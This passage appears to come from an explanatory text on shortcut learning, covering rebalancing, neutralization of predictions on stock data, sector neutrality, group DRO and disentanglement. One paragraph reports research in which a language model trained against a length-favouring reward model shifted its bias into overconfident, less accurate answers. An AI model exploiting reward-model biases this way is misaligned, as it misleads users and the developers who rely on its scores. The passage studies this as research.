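Rebalancing directly weakens the link between the proxy and the outcome. In the shop's data, the developer weights each day by 5/9 if the proxy was right and by 5 if it was wrong. The proxy is then right half the time in the weighted data, and the best rule is the majority vote of the core features. Using that rule lowers accuracy by 12.6 points while the proxy still works.

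For a table of inputs, deleting the proxy's column has the same effect as rebalancing and wastes no data. Rebalancing is more useful when the developer can't delete the proxy, such as which hospital took an X-ray. Zech and colleagues in effect tested rebalancing with their training sets. The network trained on equal pneumonia rates at both hospitals scored lowest on held-out X-rays but highest at a third hospital. Similarly, Clark and colleagues' networks trained with a watermark on half of each class scored the same no matter which test images had watermarks.

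Rebalancing doesn't always make a model learn the core feature. On Chou and Hoang's unusually hard task, the larger transformers learned the general rule more often when the shortcut was right in 90% of the examples than when it was right in half.

A model can also use a proxy that has no correlation with the outcome. Suppose one measurement from an X-ray rises with both disease and the brightness of the hospital's scanner. The measurement has a correlation of 0.6 with disease and 0.5 with the hospital, and the data has been rebalanced so that hospital and disease are uncorrelated. If all three variables have variance 1, the best linear prediction of disease is 0.8 times the measurement minus 0.4 times the hospital. The model uses the hospital to correct for the scanner's brightness, which is reasonable as long as new hospitals don't have different scanners.

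### Making the predictions uncorrelated with a feature

Neutralization leaves the training data and the model alone and changes the finished predictions. Let $y$ be the vector of predictions (not outcomes), and let $X$ be a matrix with one row per case and one column for each feature to remove. The neutralized predictions are

$$\hat{y} = y - \beta X X^{+} y ,$$

where $X^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $X$, a version of the inverse that also exists for matrices that are not square. The product $X^{+}y$ contains the coefficients of a least-squares regression of the predictions on the features, and $XX^{+}y$ is the fitted part. The number $\beta$, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the correction. At $\beta = 1$, the developer subtracts everything in the predictions that is a linear function of the chosen features.

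Suppose the predictions are $0.8s + 0.6c$, where $s$ is a proxy and $c$ a core feature, both with mean zero and variance 1. If the two are uncorrelated, removing $s$ leaves $0.6c$. If their correlation is 0.5, the regression coefficient on $s$ is 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1, because $s$ also gets credit for the part of $c$ that moves with it. Subtracting $1.1s$ leaves

$$0.6c - 0.3s ,$$

which has a standard deviation of 0.52, compared with 0.6 for the core part of the original predictions. A quarter of the variance that came from the core feature has gone along with the proxy.

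The neutralized predictions are uncorrelated with $s$ but still depend on it, with a coefficient of −0.3. If the correlation between $s$ and $c$ later falls to zero and the developer keeps subtracting $1.1s$, the predictions will again be correlated with $s$, this time negatively, at −0.45. Recalculating the regression in each period avoids this, because the developer would then subtract only $0.8s$. A fund that ranks many stocks every week can do that, but a café that makes one forecast a day has to use a coefficient estimated from earlier days.

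At partial strength, the exposure falls proportionally less than the coefficient on the proxy. With uncorrelated features and $\beta = 0.5$, the predictions become $0.4s + 0.6c$. This halves the coefficient, but the exposure falls only from 0.80 to 0.55 because the predictions as a whole also become smaller.

Neutralizing predictions against many features is risky on a small dataset for another reason. A regression on $k$ features explains about $k/n$ of the variance of $n$ predictions even if the features are pure noise. With 420 features and 5,000 cases, neutralization removes about 8% of the variance by chance, but with 500 cases it removes 84%.

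The shop example shows what neutralization can and can't restore. The table gives the correlation between forecasts and outcomes when the developer removes the proxy at full strength and recalculates the regression for each period.

| Forecast | Proxy right on 90% of days | Proxy right on 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Best rule for the 90% period | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| The same rule, neutralized | 0.24 | 0.41 |
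| Majority of the core features | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| The same vote, neutralized | 0.23 | 0.57 |

After the proxy fails, neutralization improves the best rule from 0.32 to 0.41, but the majority vote would have reached 0.57. The rule uses the core features only when all three disagree with the proxy, so its predictions lack most of their information, and a correction made after training can't recover it.

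While the proxy works, neutralization damages even the majority vote, which doesn't use the proxy. The vote has a correlation of 0.45 with the proxy, so the developer subtracts 0.45 times the proxy from it. This shrinks the forecast to a size of 0.55 when the two agree and increases it to 1.45 when they disagree. The small forecasts are right 97% of the time and the large ones 29%, so neutralization puts the most weight on the least accurate forecasts.

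### Penalties during training

A developer can instead penalise the association between the predictions and the proxy during training. This pushes the model towards learning other features, which neutralization afterwards can't do. Ordinary correlation detects only linear relationships, so some developers penalise the *distance correlation*, which is zero only if the two variables are independent.

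To calculate it, take the distance between every pair of examples in the proxy, and do the same for the predictions. From each distance, subtract the averages of its row and column in the table of distances and add the overall average. If $A_{ij}$ and $B_{ij}$ are the results for the proxy and the predictions, the distance correlation is the square root of

$$\frac{\sum_{ij} A_{ij}B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} A_{ij}^2 \sum_{ij} B_{ij}^2}} .$$

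Suppose cold, mild and hot days are equally common, with temperatures of −1, 0 and 1. A model forecasts 1 on cold and hot days and 0 on mild ones. The forecasts depend entirely on temperature, but their ordinary correlation with it is zero, so neutralization would leave them unchanged. Their distance correlation with temperature is 0.56, so a penalty on distance correlation would act on them.

A penalty on the overall association has the same fault as neutralization in the shop example, because it would penalize the majority vote for being right on the same days as the proxy. Calculating the penalty separately for days with high sales and days with low sales avoids this, because the majority vote is independent of the proxy within each group. The penalty still applies to the best rule for the period, which remains associated with the proxy within each group.

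### Neutralization on stock data

Most of the evidence on neutralization comes from Numerai's tournament. *Model Diagnostics* fully neutralized the validation predictions of Numerai's example model against all 310 features. The largest exposure fell from 0.2955 to 0.0153, probably not reaching zero because the exposure measure uses ranks and the regression does not. The average correlation with the outcome fell from 0.0291 to 0.0255, but the Sharpe ratio rose from 0.96 to 1.24 because the scores varied about a third less between eras. The scores for the model's two losing eras became positive.

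The same operation ruined a linear model. If the predictions are a linear function of the features, the regression fits them perfectly and leaves only rounding error, which the code then rescales to a normal size. Full neutralization against every input therefore keeps only the nonlinear part of a model's predictions and discards any useful linear signal.

The post's original code fits one regression to the whole validation period, which can leave a positive exposure in one era and a negative one in another. Several people who replied to the post recommended a separate regression for each era. Another posted code that reduces only the exposures above a chosen limit, so that small and possibly useful ones can remain.

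Wong and Barahona (2023), in *Online learning techniques for prediction of temporal tabular datasets with regime changes*, tested neutralization on a larger version of the Numerai data, with 1,181 features. Their models ranked stocks by expected return over the next 20 trading days. They trained on data from 2003 to July 2012, chose settings on data from December 2012 to November 2014, and tested on the weeks from May 2015 to September 2022. Each result uses the average prediction of ten models with different random seeds.

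Each week, they neutralized the predictions at full strength against 420 features that Numerai had labelled risky. Two of the models were gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. The version with dropout ignores some of the earlier trees while fitting each new one. *Drawdown* is the largest fall from a peak in the cumulative score.

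| Model | Neutralized | Mean correlation | Volatility | Sharpe ratio | Drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees with dropout | No | 0.0278 | 0.0284 | 0.98 | 0.162 |
| | Yes | 0.0215 | 0.0182 | 1.18 | 0.115 |
| Ordinary boosted trees | No | 0.0262 | 0.0321 | 0.81 | 0.238 |
| | Yes | 0.0204 | 0.0211 | 0.97 | 0.200 |
| Neural network | No | 0.0258 | 0.0289 | 0.89 | 0.167 |
| | Yes | 0.0179 | 0.0203 | 0.88 | 0.261 |

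For both kinds of tree, the mean correlation fell by less than a quarter and the volatility by about a third, so the Sharpe ratio rose. For the neural network, both fell by about 30%, so the ratio hardly changed. According to the paper's text, drawdown fell for all models, but its table shows an increase of more than half for the neural network.

That increase came in calm markets. Wong and Barahona divided the test weeks by how much the returns of a simple momentum strategy had varied over the past year. In volatile periods, neutralization reduced the network's drawdown from 0.125 to 0.033. In calm periods, it raised the drawdown from 0.167 to 0.261. A run of small losses can add up to a large fall even when weekly returns vary less.

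### Choosing what to remove

A fixed list of risky features can go out of date, so Wong and Barahona also chose 420 features anew each week. They calculated each feature's correlation with the outcome over 52 past weeks, with a six-week delay because outcomes take time to arrive. They then removed the features whose correlations had the lowest average, the highest average, the least variation or the most. The table gives the Sharpe ratios.

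| Features removed | Trees with dropout | Ordinary trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Fixed list | 1.18 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Lowest average | 1.46 | 1.27 | 1.14 |
| Highest average | 1.18 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Least variation | 1.22 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Most variation | 1.34 | 1.20 | 1.12 |

Removing the features with the lowest recent correlation worked best for every model. It also reduced the neural network's drawdown to 0.081, about half the drawdown without neutralization. The paper describes all four changing sets as better than the fixed list, but removing the features with the highest average gave slightly lower Sharpe ratios for both kinds of tree.

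This pattern is a problem for anyone who hopes to remove a shortcut before it fails. A proxy that still works has a high recent correlation, and removing such features helped least. Removing features that had already been doing badly helped most. If a feature's correlation suddenly changes from 0.02 to −0.02, its 52-week average reaches zero after 26 weeks, and the developer learns this six weeks later. The rule may therefore shorten a bad period, but it can't prevent the first losses.

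It is also unclear how much the choice of features matters. Averaging the predictions from all five lists gave the trees with dropout a Sharpe ratio of 1.43, without needing to know in advance which list would do best. When Wong and Barahona instead drew 100 random lists of 420 features, averaging the ten best versions gave 1.45. They picked those ten using the test period, which favours the random lists. But random lists could plausibly work well even without this advantage, because each feature is on about 36% of them, so averaging over many lists resembles weakly neutralizing every feature.

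### Pruning the early trees

Boosted trees allow an alternative that takes less compute and needs no list of features. The early trees capture the strongest and mostly linear relationships, so Wong and Barahona left some of them out when making predictions. Omitting the first 250 raised the Sharpe ratio of the ordinary boosted trees from 0.81 to 0.98 and reduced drawdown from 0.238 to 0.149.

Pruning reduced the mean correlation by only 3%, from 0.0262 to 0.0253, while neutralization against the fixed list reduced it by 22% and gave about the same Sharpe ratio. Pruning helped less for the trees with dropout, whose training already limits the influence of the early trees. Their Sharpe ratio rose from 0.98 to 1.05 at most. After neutralization, pruning added little to either model, which suggests that both methods remove much the same thing.

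Wong and Barahona tried to spread reliance across features during training, with less success. They set random inputs to zero and also added products of pairs of features. This lowered the test Sharpe ratio of three of the four models they tested with and without these changes, including the trees with dropout (from 0.98 to 0.83). Since they made both changes together, the products may have caused the drop.

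### These gains are backtest results too

All of these improvements are backtest results, so the earlier objections apply to them. *Model Diagnostics* neutralized the predictions for the whole validation period in one regression, which used features from later eras to adjust predictions for earlier ones. A live forecaster couldn't do this. The regression used no outcomes, so the leak is probably small, but a test with a separate regression for each era would have been fairer.

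Wong and Barahona kept their test period apart from training, but they scored many variants on it. For the trees with dropout, they report 16 results from the same weeks: the original predictions, the fixed list, four changing lists, four ways of choosing between lists, three levels of pruning, and the same three levels with neutralization added. These results are highly correlated, so the best score is inflated less than it would be for 16 independent trials, but it is still too optimistic. Numerai also supplied the fixed list based on internal evaluations. If those used any data from after 2015, the list reflects hindsight.

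Each outcome covers about four weeks, so the 385 test weeks contain only about 96 periods that don't overlap. A weekly Sharpe ratio near 1 therefore has a standard error of about 0.12. The rise from 0.98 to 1.18 is not much larger than that, although the difference between two versions of a model tested on the same weeks can be estimated more precisely than either ratio alone. The fall in volatility is better supported, since it occurred for all three models in both calm and volatile markets.

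### Adjusting exposure up as well as down

In *From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios*, Liang, Zohren and Cucuringu (2026) changed a trained model's reliance on its features without removing any correlation. They multiplied each input by a number before it entered the model. A multiplier above 1 strengthens the model's response to that feature, and one below 1 weakens it.

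To choose the multipliers, they estimated how much a slight increase in each feature would have changed the Sharpe ratio after trading costs in a validation year. If $\phi_i$ is the estimate for feature $i$ and $d$ is the standard deviation of the estimates across features, the multiplier for the next year is

$$1 + 0.5\tanh\left(\frac{\phi_i}{d}\right) ,$$

which always lies between 0.5 and 1.5. A "stabilised" version multiplies each year's number by the previous result, within limits of 0 and 3. A feature that scores one standard deviation above zero gets 1.38 in the first year, 2.63 after three such years, and the maximum of 3 after four. The method can therefore make a dominant feature more dominant if that feature has been profitable.

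Liang and colleagues tested boosted trees and a neural network with 18 features on 346 large US stocks from 2006 to 2024. They set the multipliers for each trading year using only information from before that year. The table gives the most successful rule for each model, which was the stabilised rule in both cases. The trees did best with multipliers averaged across both models, and the network did best with its own.

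| Model | Sharpe ratio before costs | Sharpe ratio after costs | Daily turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, original | 1.02 | 0.62 | 13.2% |
| Boosted trees, adjusted | 1.17 | 0.76 | 14.1% |
| Neural network, original | 1.31 | 0.58 | 26.7% |
| Neural network, adjusted | 1.15 | 0.83 | 13.0% |

The network's gain came entirely from trading less. At a cost of 0.05% per unit of turnover, halving the turnover saved about 1.7 percentage points a year, while the return before costs fell by a quarter of a percentage point. Only the trees' selection of investments improved after the adjustment.

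This is partly because some estimates persisted from year to year much more than others. For the network, estimates of how much trading each feature caused had a median correlation of 0.99 between the validation year and the next year. For contributions to the Sharpe ratio before costs, the median correlation was only 0.07. A developer could therefore predict which features would be expensive, but could barely predict which would earn money. For the trees, the correlation for Sharpe ratio contributions was 0.39, so past contributions predicted future ones better.

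Liang and colleagues compared four rules on each of the two models. The Sharpe ratio after costs rose in all eight cases. The increase was significant in seven, one of them only at the 10% level. This consistency makes it less likely that the gains came only from picking the best rule. But the backtest assumes the trading costs, and the network's gain depends on them.

### When does removing a sector's influence pay?

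Fund managers have long faced a version of this choice. A company's book-to-market ratio (its accounting value divided by its market value) can predict returns because cheap industries do better or because companies that are cheap for their industry do better. Technology companies tend to have low ratios, so a strategy that buys stocks with high ratios and shorts those with low ones is mostly a bet against technology. A *sector-neutral* strategy avoids that bet by comparing each company only with others in its industry.

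Ehsani, Harvey and Li (2023), in *Is Sector Neutrality in Factor Investing a Mistake?*, worked out a condition for when to drop the sector part. Let $SR_A$ be the Sharpe ratio of the part of the strategy that bets across sectors, $SR_W$ that of the part that bets within sectors, and $\rho$ the correlation between their returns. If the within-sector part is the better one, and the Sharpe ratios and the correlation are positive, the sector part adds nothing useful when

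$$\frac{SR_A}{SR_W} \le \rho .$$

A weaker signal is worth keeping if it is nearly as good as the stronger one or sufficiently different from it.

Ehsani and colleagues examined strategies based on company size, value, profitability, investment and momentum, using US data from 1963 to 2020. For *long–short* strategies, which buy some stocks and bet against others, the average ratio was 0.18 and the average correlation 0.46, so neutralization should help. It should not help *long-only* strategies, which just buy stocks, because their ratio averaged 0.93 and their correlation 0.75. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the historical returns, keeping the sector part gave the better strategy in 20% of trials for long–short portfolios and 78% for long-only ones.

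Sector neutralization removed about two-thirds of the variance of the long–short value strategy but almost none of its return. The standard strategy earned 0.23% a month, of which the within-sector part contributed 0.22% and the sector part only 0.01%.

Neutralization can still help when the condition fails. Suppose the ideal strategy has a sector exposure of 5% and the actual one has 50%. Removing the exposure completely may be better than leaving it at 50%, even though keeping a little would be best. Ehsani and colleagues found such cases among long–short strategies, which have large sector exposures. The value-weighted investment strategy failed the condition, with a ratio of 0.37 and a correlation of 0.31, but neutralization still raised its Sharpe ratio.

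The condition also relies on past Sharpe ratios, which are hard to measure. In the long-only case, the average sector part had a Sharpe ratio of 0.50, and the threshold was 0.75 × 0.54, or about 0.41. For a single strategy with these values, the difference of 0.09 is about one standard error even with 57 years of data. With five years, the standard error would be about 0.3. If the weaker signal is a proxy that worked throughout the backtest, its past Sharpe ratio will be a reason to keep it until the proxy stops working.

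## What other remedies work, and when is a dominant feature worth keeping?

Neutralization corrects a model's predictions after training. Other remedies change how the model learns, which examples it learns from, or how it represents its inputs. Each addresses a particular cause of reliance on a proxy, so a remedy that helps on one dataset may do nothing on another.

### Changing how the model learns

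Spectral decoupling targets gradient starvation, in which a strong feature makes the model so confident that it hardly learns the weaker ones. The method comes from *Gradient Starvation* and replaces weight decay with a penalty on the size of the outputs. If $y_i = \pm 1$ is the outcome and $f_i$ the model's output for example $i$, the loss is

$$\sum_i \log\left(1+e^{-y_i f_i}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i f_i^2 .$$

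For an example with margin $m$, the first term pushes the margin up with strength $1/(1+e^m)$, and the penalty pushes it down with strength $\lambda m$. With $\lambda = 0.06$, the two cancel at a margin of about 2. Beyond that, extra confidence from the proxy raises the loss. To lower the loss further, the model has to bring all the examples to about the same margin, which usually requires other features.

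Pezeshki and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits coloured red or green. The task was to separate 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels were wrong, so a rule based on shape could be right at most 75% of the time. Colour matched the label for 90% of the images in one training set, 80% in another and only 10% in the test set. Ordinary training scored 23.7% on the test set and spectral decoupling 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey images. The network trained with spectral decoupling had still learned the colours. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the colour, it scored 9.4%, the same as the ordinary network. But it was less confident about colour and had also learned the shapes, which usually determined its answer. The researchers used the test conditions to tune every method, so a developer who doesn't know how the proxy will fail should expect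 worse results.

The penalty can't help if the proxy and the core feature always agree. In the earlier example, where the proxy always equalled $3y$ and the core feature $y$, the proxy still contributes nine times as much to the output as the core feature, whatever margin the penalty allows.

*Random feature dropout* hides a random selection of the inputs at each training step, so the model can't rely on any one of them. In the shop example, linear regression always follows the proxy. If the developer hides each input half the time and scales up the rest to compensate, the proxy's coefficient falls from 0.66 to 0.34, while each core feature's falls only from 0.14 to 0.13. The three core features together now outweigh the proxy when they all disagree with it. This raises accuracy from 90.0% to 91.0% while the proxy works, and from 50.0% to 65.8% if it becomes uninformative. A majority vote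 of the core features would score 78.4% in the second case, but hiding inputs more often doesn't produce one, because the proxy's coefficient stays at least twice as large as each core feature's.

Dropout works less well when features are duplicated. If three columns carry the same proxy, hiding half the inputs at random removes all three only one time in eight. There is also little evidence that dropout helps in real forecasts, because Wong and Barahona's test on stock data combined it with another change.

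Ordinary penalties on the coefficients are less dependable. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) shows that an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, can strengthen a shortcut. Suppose the outcome is the sum of two causes and a proxy happens to equal that sum. A model that uses both causes needs two coefficients of 1, while a model that uses the proxy needs only one, so the L1 penalty favours the proxy. An L2 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients, gives the proxy a coefficient of about 2/3 and each cause about 1/3. The paper proves that L2 penalties shrink the coefficients of shortcuts, but they also shrink those of real causes.

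### Giving more weight to the exceptions

*Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) acts on the imbalance in the data. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, to which the few exceptions contribute little. Group DRO instead minimises the loss in the worst group, which Ye and colleagues write as

$$\max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(x),y)\mid \text{group } g\right] ,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example and each group is a combination of outcome and proxy. During training, the method gives more weight to whichever groups currently have a high loss. If the shop's developer used it to choose the rule with the best accuracy on the worse of two groups, the days when the proxy was right and the days when it was wrong, it would select the majority vote.

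One test is to tell blond from dark hair in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. Blond men make up only 0.85% of the training images. In *Gradient Starvation*, ordinary training reached 94.6% accuracy on average but only 40.4% in the worst group. Group DRO raised the worst group to 87.8% and lowered the average to 91.8%. Spectral decoupling reached 83.2% in the worst group and 91.6% on average without using the gender labels in its loss, though this version had four settings to tune.

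Once a large network fits every training example, as Sagawa and colleagues' bird classifier did, its training loss is close to zero in all groups, so group DRO has little loss left to reduce. Developers therefore combine group DRO with strong regularisation or stop training early.

*Last-layer retraining* can help when a network's earlier layers have learned the core feature but its last layer gives that feature too little weight. The developer trains the network on all the data, freezes everything except the last layer, and refits that layer on a small dataset in which the proxy is unrelated to the outcome. This takes little computation, but it fails if the earlier layers never learned the core feature.

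Balanced data can also make a core feature harder to learn, as in Chou and Hoang's transformer experiment. They saw the same effect in a task with three possible answers, where a shortcut that carries no information is right a third of the time. None of their larger networks learned the general rule when the shortcut was right that often. When the shortcut was right in 15% of the training examples, 93% of the networks learned the rule, and at 50%, 90% did.

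### Separating the proxy from the task

*Disentanglement* splits the network's internal representation of each image into two short lists of numbers, one for predicting the outcome and one for predicting the proxy, and penalizes any dependence between them. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) compared several versions. They also tested an adversarial method, which trains a classifier to detect the proxy in the representation and trains the network to make that classifier fail.

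They used three datasets, each with one labelled proxy: the thickness of handwritten digits, the patient's sex in chest X-rays, and an artificial filter on retinal scans. The proxy matched the outcome in 95% of the training images. The table gives the AUROC on test images where this link was reversed, and the training time on the X-rays.

| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans | Minutes, X-rays |
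|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 6 |
| Rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 2 |
| Adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 19 |
| Distance correlation penalty | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 14 |
| Same penalty with rebalancing | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 3 |
| Mutual information penalty | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52 |

Rebalancing alone, which repeats the rare combinations in training, achieved most of the improvement. Adding the distance correlation penalty made a clear difference only for the retinal scans. For the X-rays, the gain of 0.01 was much smaller than the standard deviation across training runs, which was 0.04 to 0.05.

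The penalty did reduce how much the representation revealed about the patient's sex. A simple classifier could identify sex from the numbers meant for diagnosing the X-rays 85% of the time after ordinary training, 67% after rebalancing and 54% after both remedies, when guessing would give 50%. But removing this information didn't necessarily improve the diagnoses. The benefits also depended on a strong proxy, since no method helped substantially on the digits when the proxy matched the outcome in 85% of the training images or fewer. Müller and Berens caution that controlling one known proxy doesn't rule out reliance on others.

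### Fixing one shortcut can strengthen another

To study this problem, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built UrbanCars, a dataset with two proxies. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each picture shows a car on a city or country background, with a second object such as a fire hydrant or a cow beside it. The background and the object each match the car in 95% of the training pictures, so neither matches in only 0.25%.

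The table gives accuracy in percent, calculated from the reported gaps. The "Usual mix" column weights each group by its share of the training data. The other columns cover pictures where the background, the object or both are unusual for the car.

| Method and labels used in training | Usual mix | Background unusual | Object unusual | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.6 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
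| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6 | 80.7 | 88.0 | 75.2 |
| Group DRO, background only | 96.0 | 91.8 | 69.1 | 39.5 |
| Group DRO, object only | 95.7 | 64.3 | 95.2 | 40.8 |
| Last-layer retraining, both labels | 89.7 | 79.0 | 82.8 | 44.5 |
| Last-layer retraining, background only | 97.4 | 87.6 | 83.8 | 38.5 |
| Spectral decoupling, no labels | 97.3 | 82.3 | 93.7 | 61.2 |

When group DRO used only the background labels, accuracy on pictures with an unusual object fell by 17 points. When it used only the object labels, accuracy on pictures with an unusual background fell by 18 points. Last-layer retraining had a smaller side effect of the same kind.

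Accuracy nevertheless rose where both proxies misled. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains how both can happen. In a simplified linear model, each feature adds its log-odds of being right if it points to the correct class and subtracts them if it points to the wrong one. The model is correct when the total is positive. Suppose the core feature is right in 90% of cases, a value of 2.2, and two proxies, the background and the object, are each right in 95%, a value of 2.9. If only the background misleads, the total is 2.2 − 2.9 + 2.9 = 2.2, and the model is correct because the object cancels the background. Removing the model's reliance on the object leaves 2.2 − 2.9 = −0.7, so the model is wrong. If both proxies mislead, the same change raises the total from −3.7 to −0.7, which is closer to zero, but the model is still wrong.

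Alavi proves that in this model, removing another proxy never reduces accuracy in the worst group, though it can reduce accuracy in other groups. Removing every proxy isn't always necessary. If the core feature were right in 96% of cases, with a value of 3.2, it could overrule one remaining proxy. But the guarantee holds only when removal eliminates the proxy's influence completely, which common image alterations don't do. CutMix, which pastes part of one training picture into another, lowered accuracy on UrbanCars pictures with two unusual cues from 28.4% to 10.1%.

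Later work confirms that treating both proxies together helps. *GRIT* (2025) trained models on pairs of pictures that differed only in the background or only in the object. With 256 pairs in total, accuracy in the worst group was 56.7% using only background pairs, 43.8% using only object pairs, and 71.9% using both.

The same problem can occur in language models. Developers often train them against a *reward model*, which scores answers in place of human judges and tends to favour long ones. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) subtracted points for length while training a small Llama model. Its answers became shorter, but it expressed more confidence and answered fewer open factual questions correctly. When the model was trained without the length penalty, its confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the training alone did not cause the change.

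Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of answers can't show whether a fix removes the bias or moves it elsewhere. To find out, the developer has to examine what the model produces after training with the fix. They reviewed 30 published remedies, and none came with enough reported evidence to tell which had happened. For a forecaster, the equivalent is to measure reliance on all the inputs again after correcting for one.

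### Working without labels

Group DRO, last-layer retraining on balanced data and the disentanglement methods need at least some examples to be labeled for the proxy, but spectral decoupling and feature dropout don't. Other methods try to infer the labels. *Just Train Twice* briefly trains one network, treats the examples it gets wrong as the exceptions, and trains a second network with more weight on them.

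Just Train Twice's results depend on when its first network stops training. After one pass through UrbanCars, an ordinary network's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of the validation pictures and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. Just Train Twice reached 87.8% accuracy on unusual backgrounds and 82.6% on unusual objects when the first network stopped after one pass, compared with 71.3% and 89.3% when it stopped after two. In both cases, one of the two accuracies was lower than with ordinary training.

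A developer who knows what kinds of proxy a model might use, but has no labels for them on individual examples, can alter the training data. Li and colleagues swapped backgrounds and objects between car images, trained a separate last layer for each kind of alteration, and combined the layers. This gave 90.8% accuracy when both the background and the object were unusual and 96.7% on the usual mix, the best overall result on UrbanCars. The method works because changing the background doesn't change the car. A forecaster can't change an interest rate in the training data and keep the recorded outcome, because a different rate could have changed that outcome.

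Automatic alterations introduce errors, such as removing the core feature by mistake. In Alavi's model, when the core feature is right in 96% of cases and the one remaining proxy is right in 95%, the worst group stays correct only if fewer than about 1.1% of the altered examples have lost the core feature this way. If no proxy remains, the limit is 50%. Alavi's full system finds candidate proxies from a model's mistakes and generates its own edits. It did better than ordinary training on five of six benchmarks, but worse than a version with exact edits.

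Some information about the proxy has to come from outside the training data, because two explanations can fit the data equally well but differ on which feature will last. Even results described as label-free often depend on such information. For example, Li and colleagues used labelled validation pictures to decide when to stop training every UrbanCars model, including those trained without labels.

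Forecasters can sometimes use dates instead. *Invariant risk minimisation* looks for a rule that works in several environments, such as different years. It scored 67.1% on the coloured digits, about the same as spectral decoupling, because colour predicted the label more reliably in one training set than in the other. If a proxy has been equally reliable every year, the dates don't help the method detect it.

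### The case for keeping a proxy

A proxy improves predictions as long as it continues to work, so removing it can make them worse. On the coloured digits, a rule that used only colour would have been right for about 85% of the training images if the two training sets were equally large, while spectral decoupling was right for 70.0%. Spectral decoupling looks like the better method because the researchers reversed the colours in the test.

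Reward models show the same trade-off with answer length, a proxy that occurs naturally. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) found that two existing length corrections often improved scores on pairs where people preferred the shorter answer, but lowered them where people preferred the longer one. Longer answers are sometimes better, so a general correction against length also removes useful information.

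On UrbanCars, group DRO with both labels loses 6.0 points of accuracy on the usual mix of pictures compared with ordinary training, but gains 46.8 points on pictures where both cues are misleading. If the other pictures keep the usual mix, its average accuracy is higher only when pictures with two misleading cues make up more than about 11% of the total (6.0/52.8). They made up 0.25% of the training pictures. A developer who expects little change in the mix would do better with ordinary training, unless mistakes on the rare pictures are especially serious.

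The CDC's delayed flu reports were a simple, dominant predictor that kept working, and they outperformed Google Flu Trends. Last month's flu figures and this week's doctor visits measure the same epidemic, though one doesn't directly cause the other, and the link doesn't depend on how people use a search engine. The errors are also easier to anticipate. If flu grows by 20% a week, a two-week-old figure is about 31% too low. Adding Google search data still improved the estimates, so it was worth keeping the reports and combining them with the searches.

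### What a developer needs to know

The decision depends on how long the link is likely to last, how soon the developer would notice a break, and what the resulting errors would cost. Suppose the link lasts $T$ months on average, and the developer needs $d$ months to notice a break and replace the model. The proxy adds $G$ points of accuracy while it works and costs $L$ points after it fails, and each error after the break costs $k$ times as much as one before. Keeping the proxy pays on average if

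$$G\,T > k\,L\,d .$$

In the shop example, $G$ and $L$ are both 12.6 points if the proxy becomes uninformative. If the link lasts five years on average and the developer needs three months to react, keeping the proxy is worthwhile unless errors after the break are more than 20 times as harmful as errors before it. They could be if, for example, they all occur during a financial crisis.

Past stability is weak evidence about $T$. A link with a 26% chance of breaking each year still has about a 5% chance of lasting ten years. A ten-year record therefore rules out only quite fragile links, so the developer also needs to know why the link exists. The café's weekday rule depended on office working habits, which the firms could change with one announcement.

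The shop's developer could notice a break quickly by monitoring the proxy as well as the model. Suppose the proxy's accuracy falls from 90% to 50%. An alarm that goes off when the model makes at least six errors in 20 days would catch the fall about 73% of the time, with a false alarm in 0.7% of normal 20-day periods. An alarm that goes off when the proxy makes at least seven errors would catch it 94% of the time, with a false alarm in only 0.2%. The developer could keep the majority vote ready and switch to it when the alarm goes off. Where outcomes take years to arrive, as in forecasts of long-term survival, the same alarm would come too late to prevent most of the damage.

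The harm from errors also depends on whom they affect. A model that recognises collapsed lungs by the chest drain used to treat them fails on the patients who still need treatment, so a stable link between drains and collapsed lungs doesn't justify relying on the drain.
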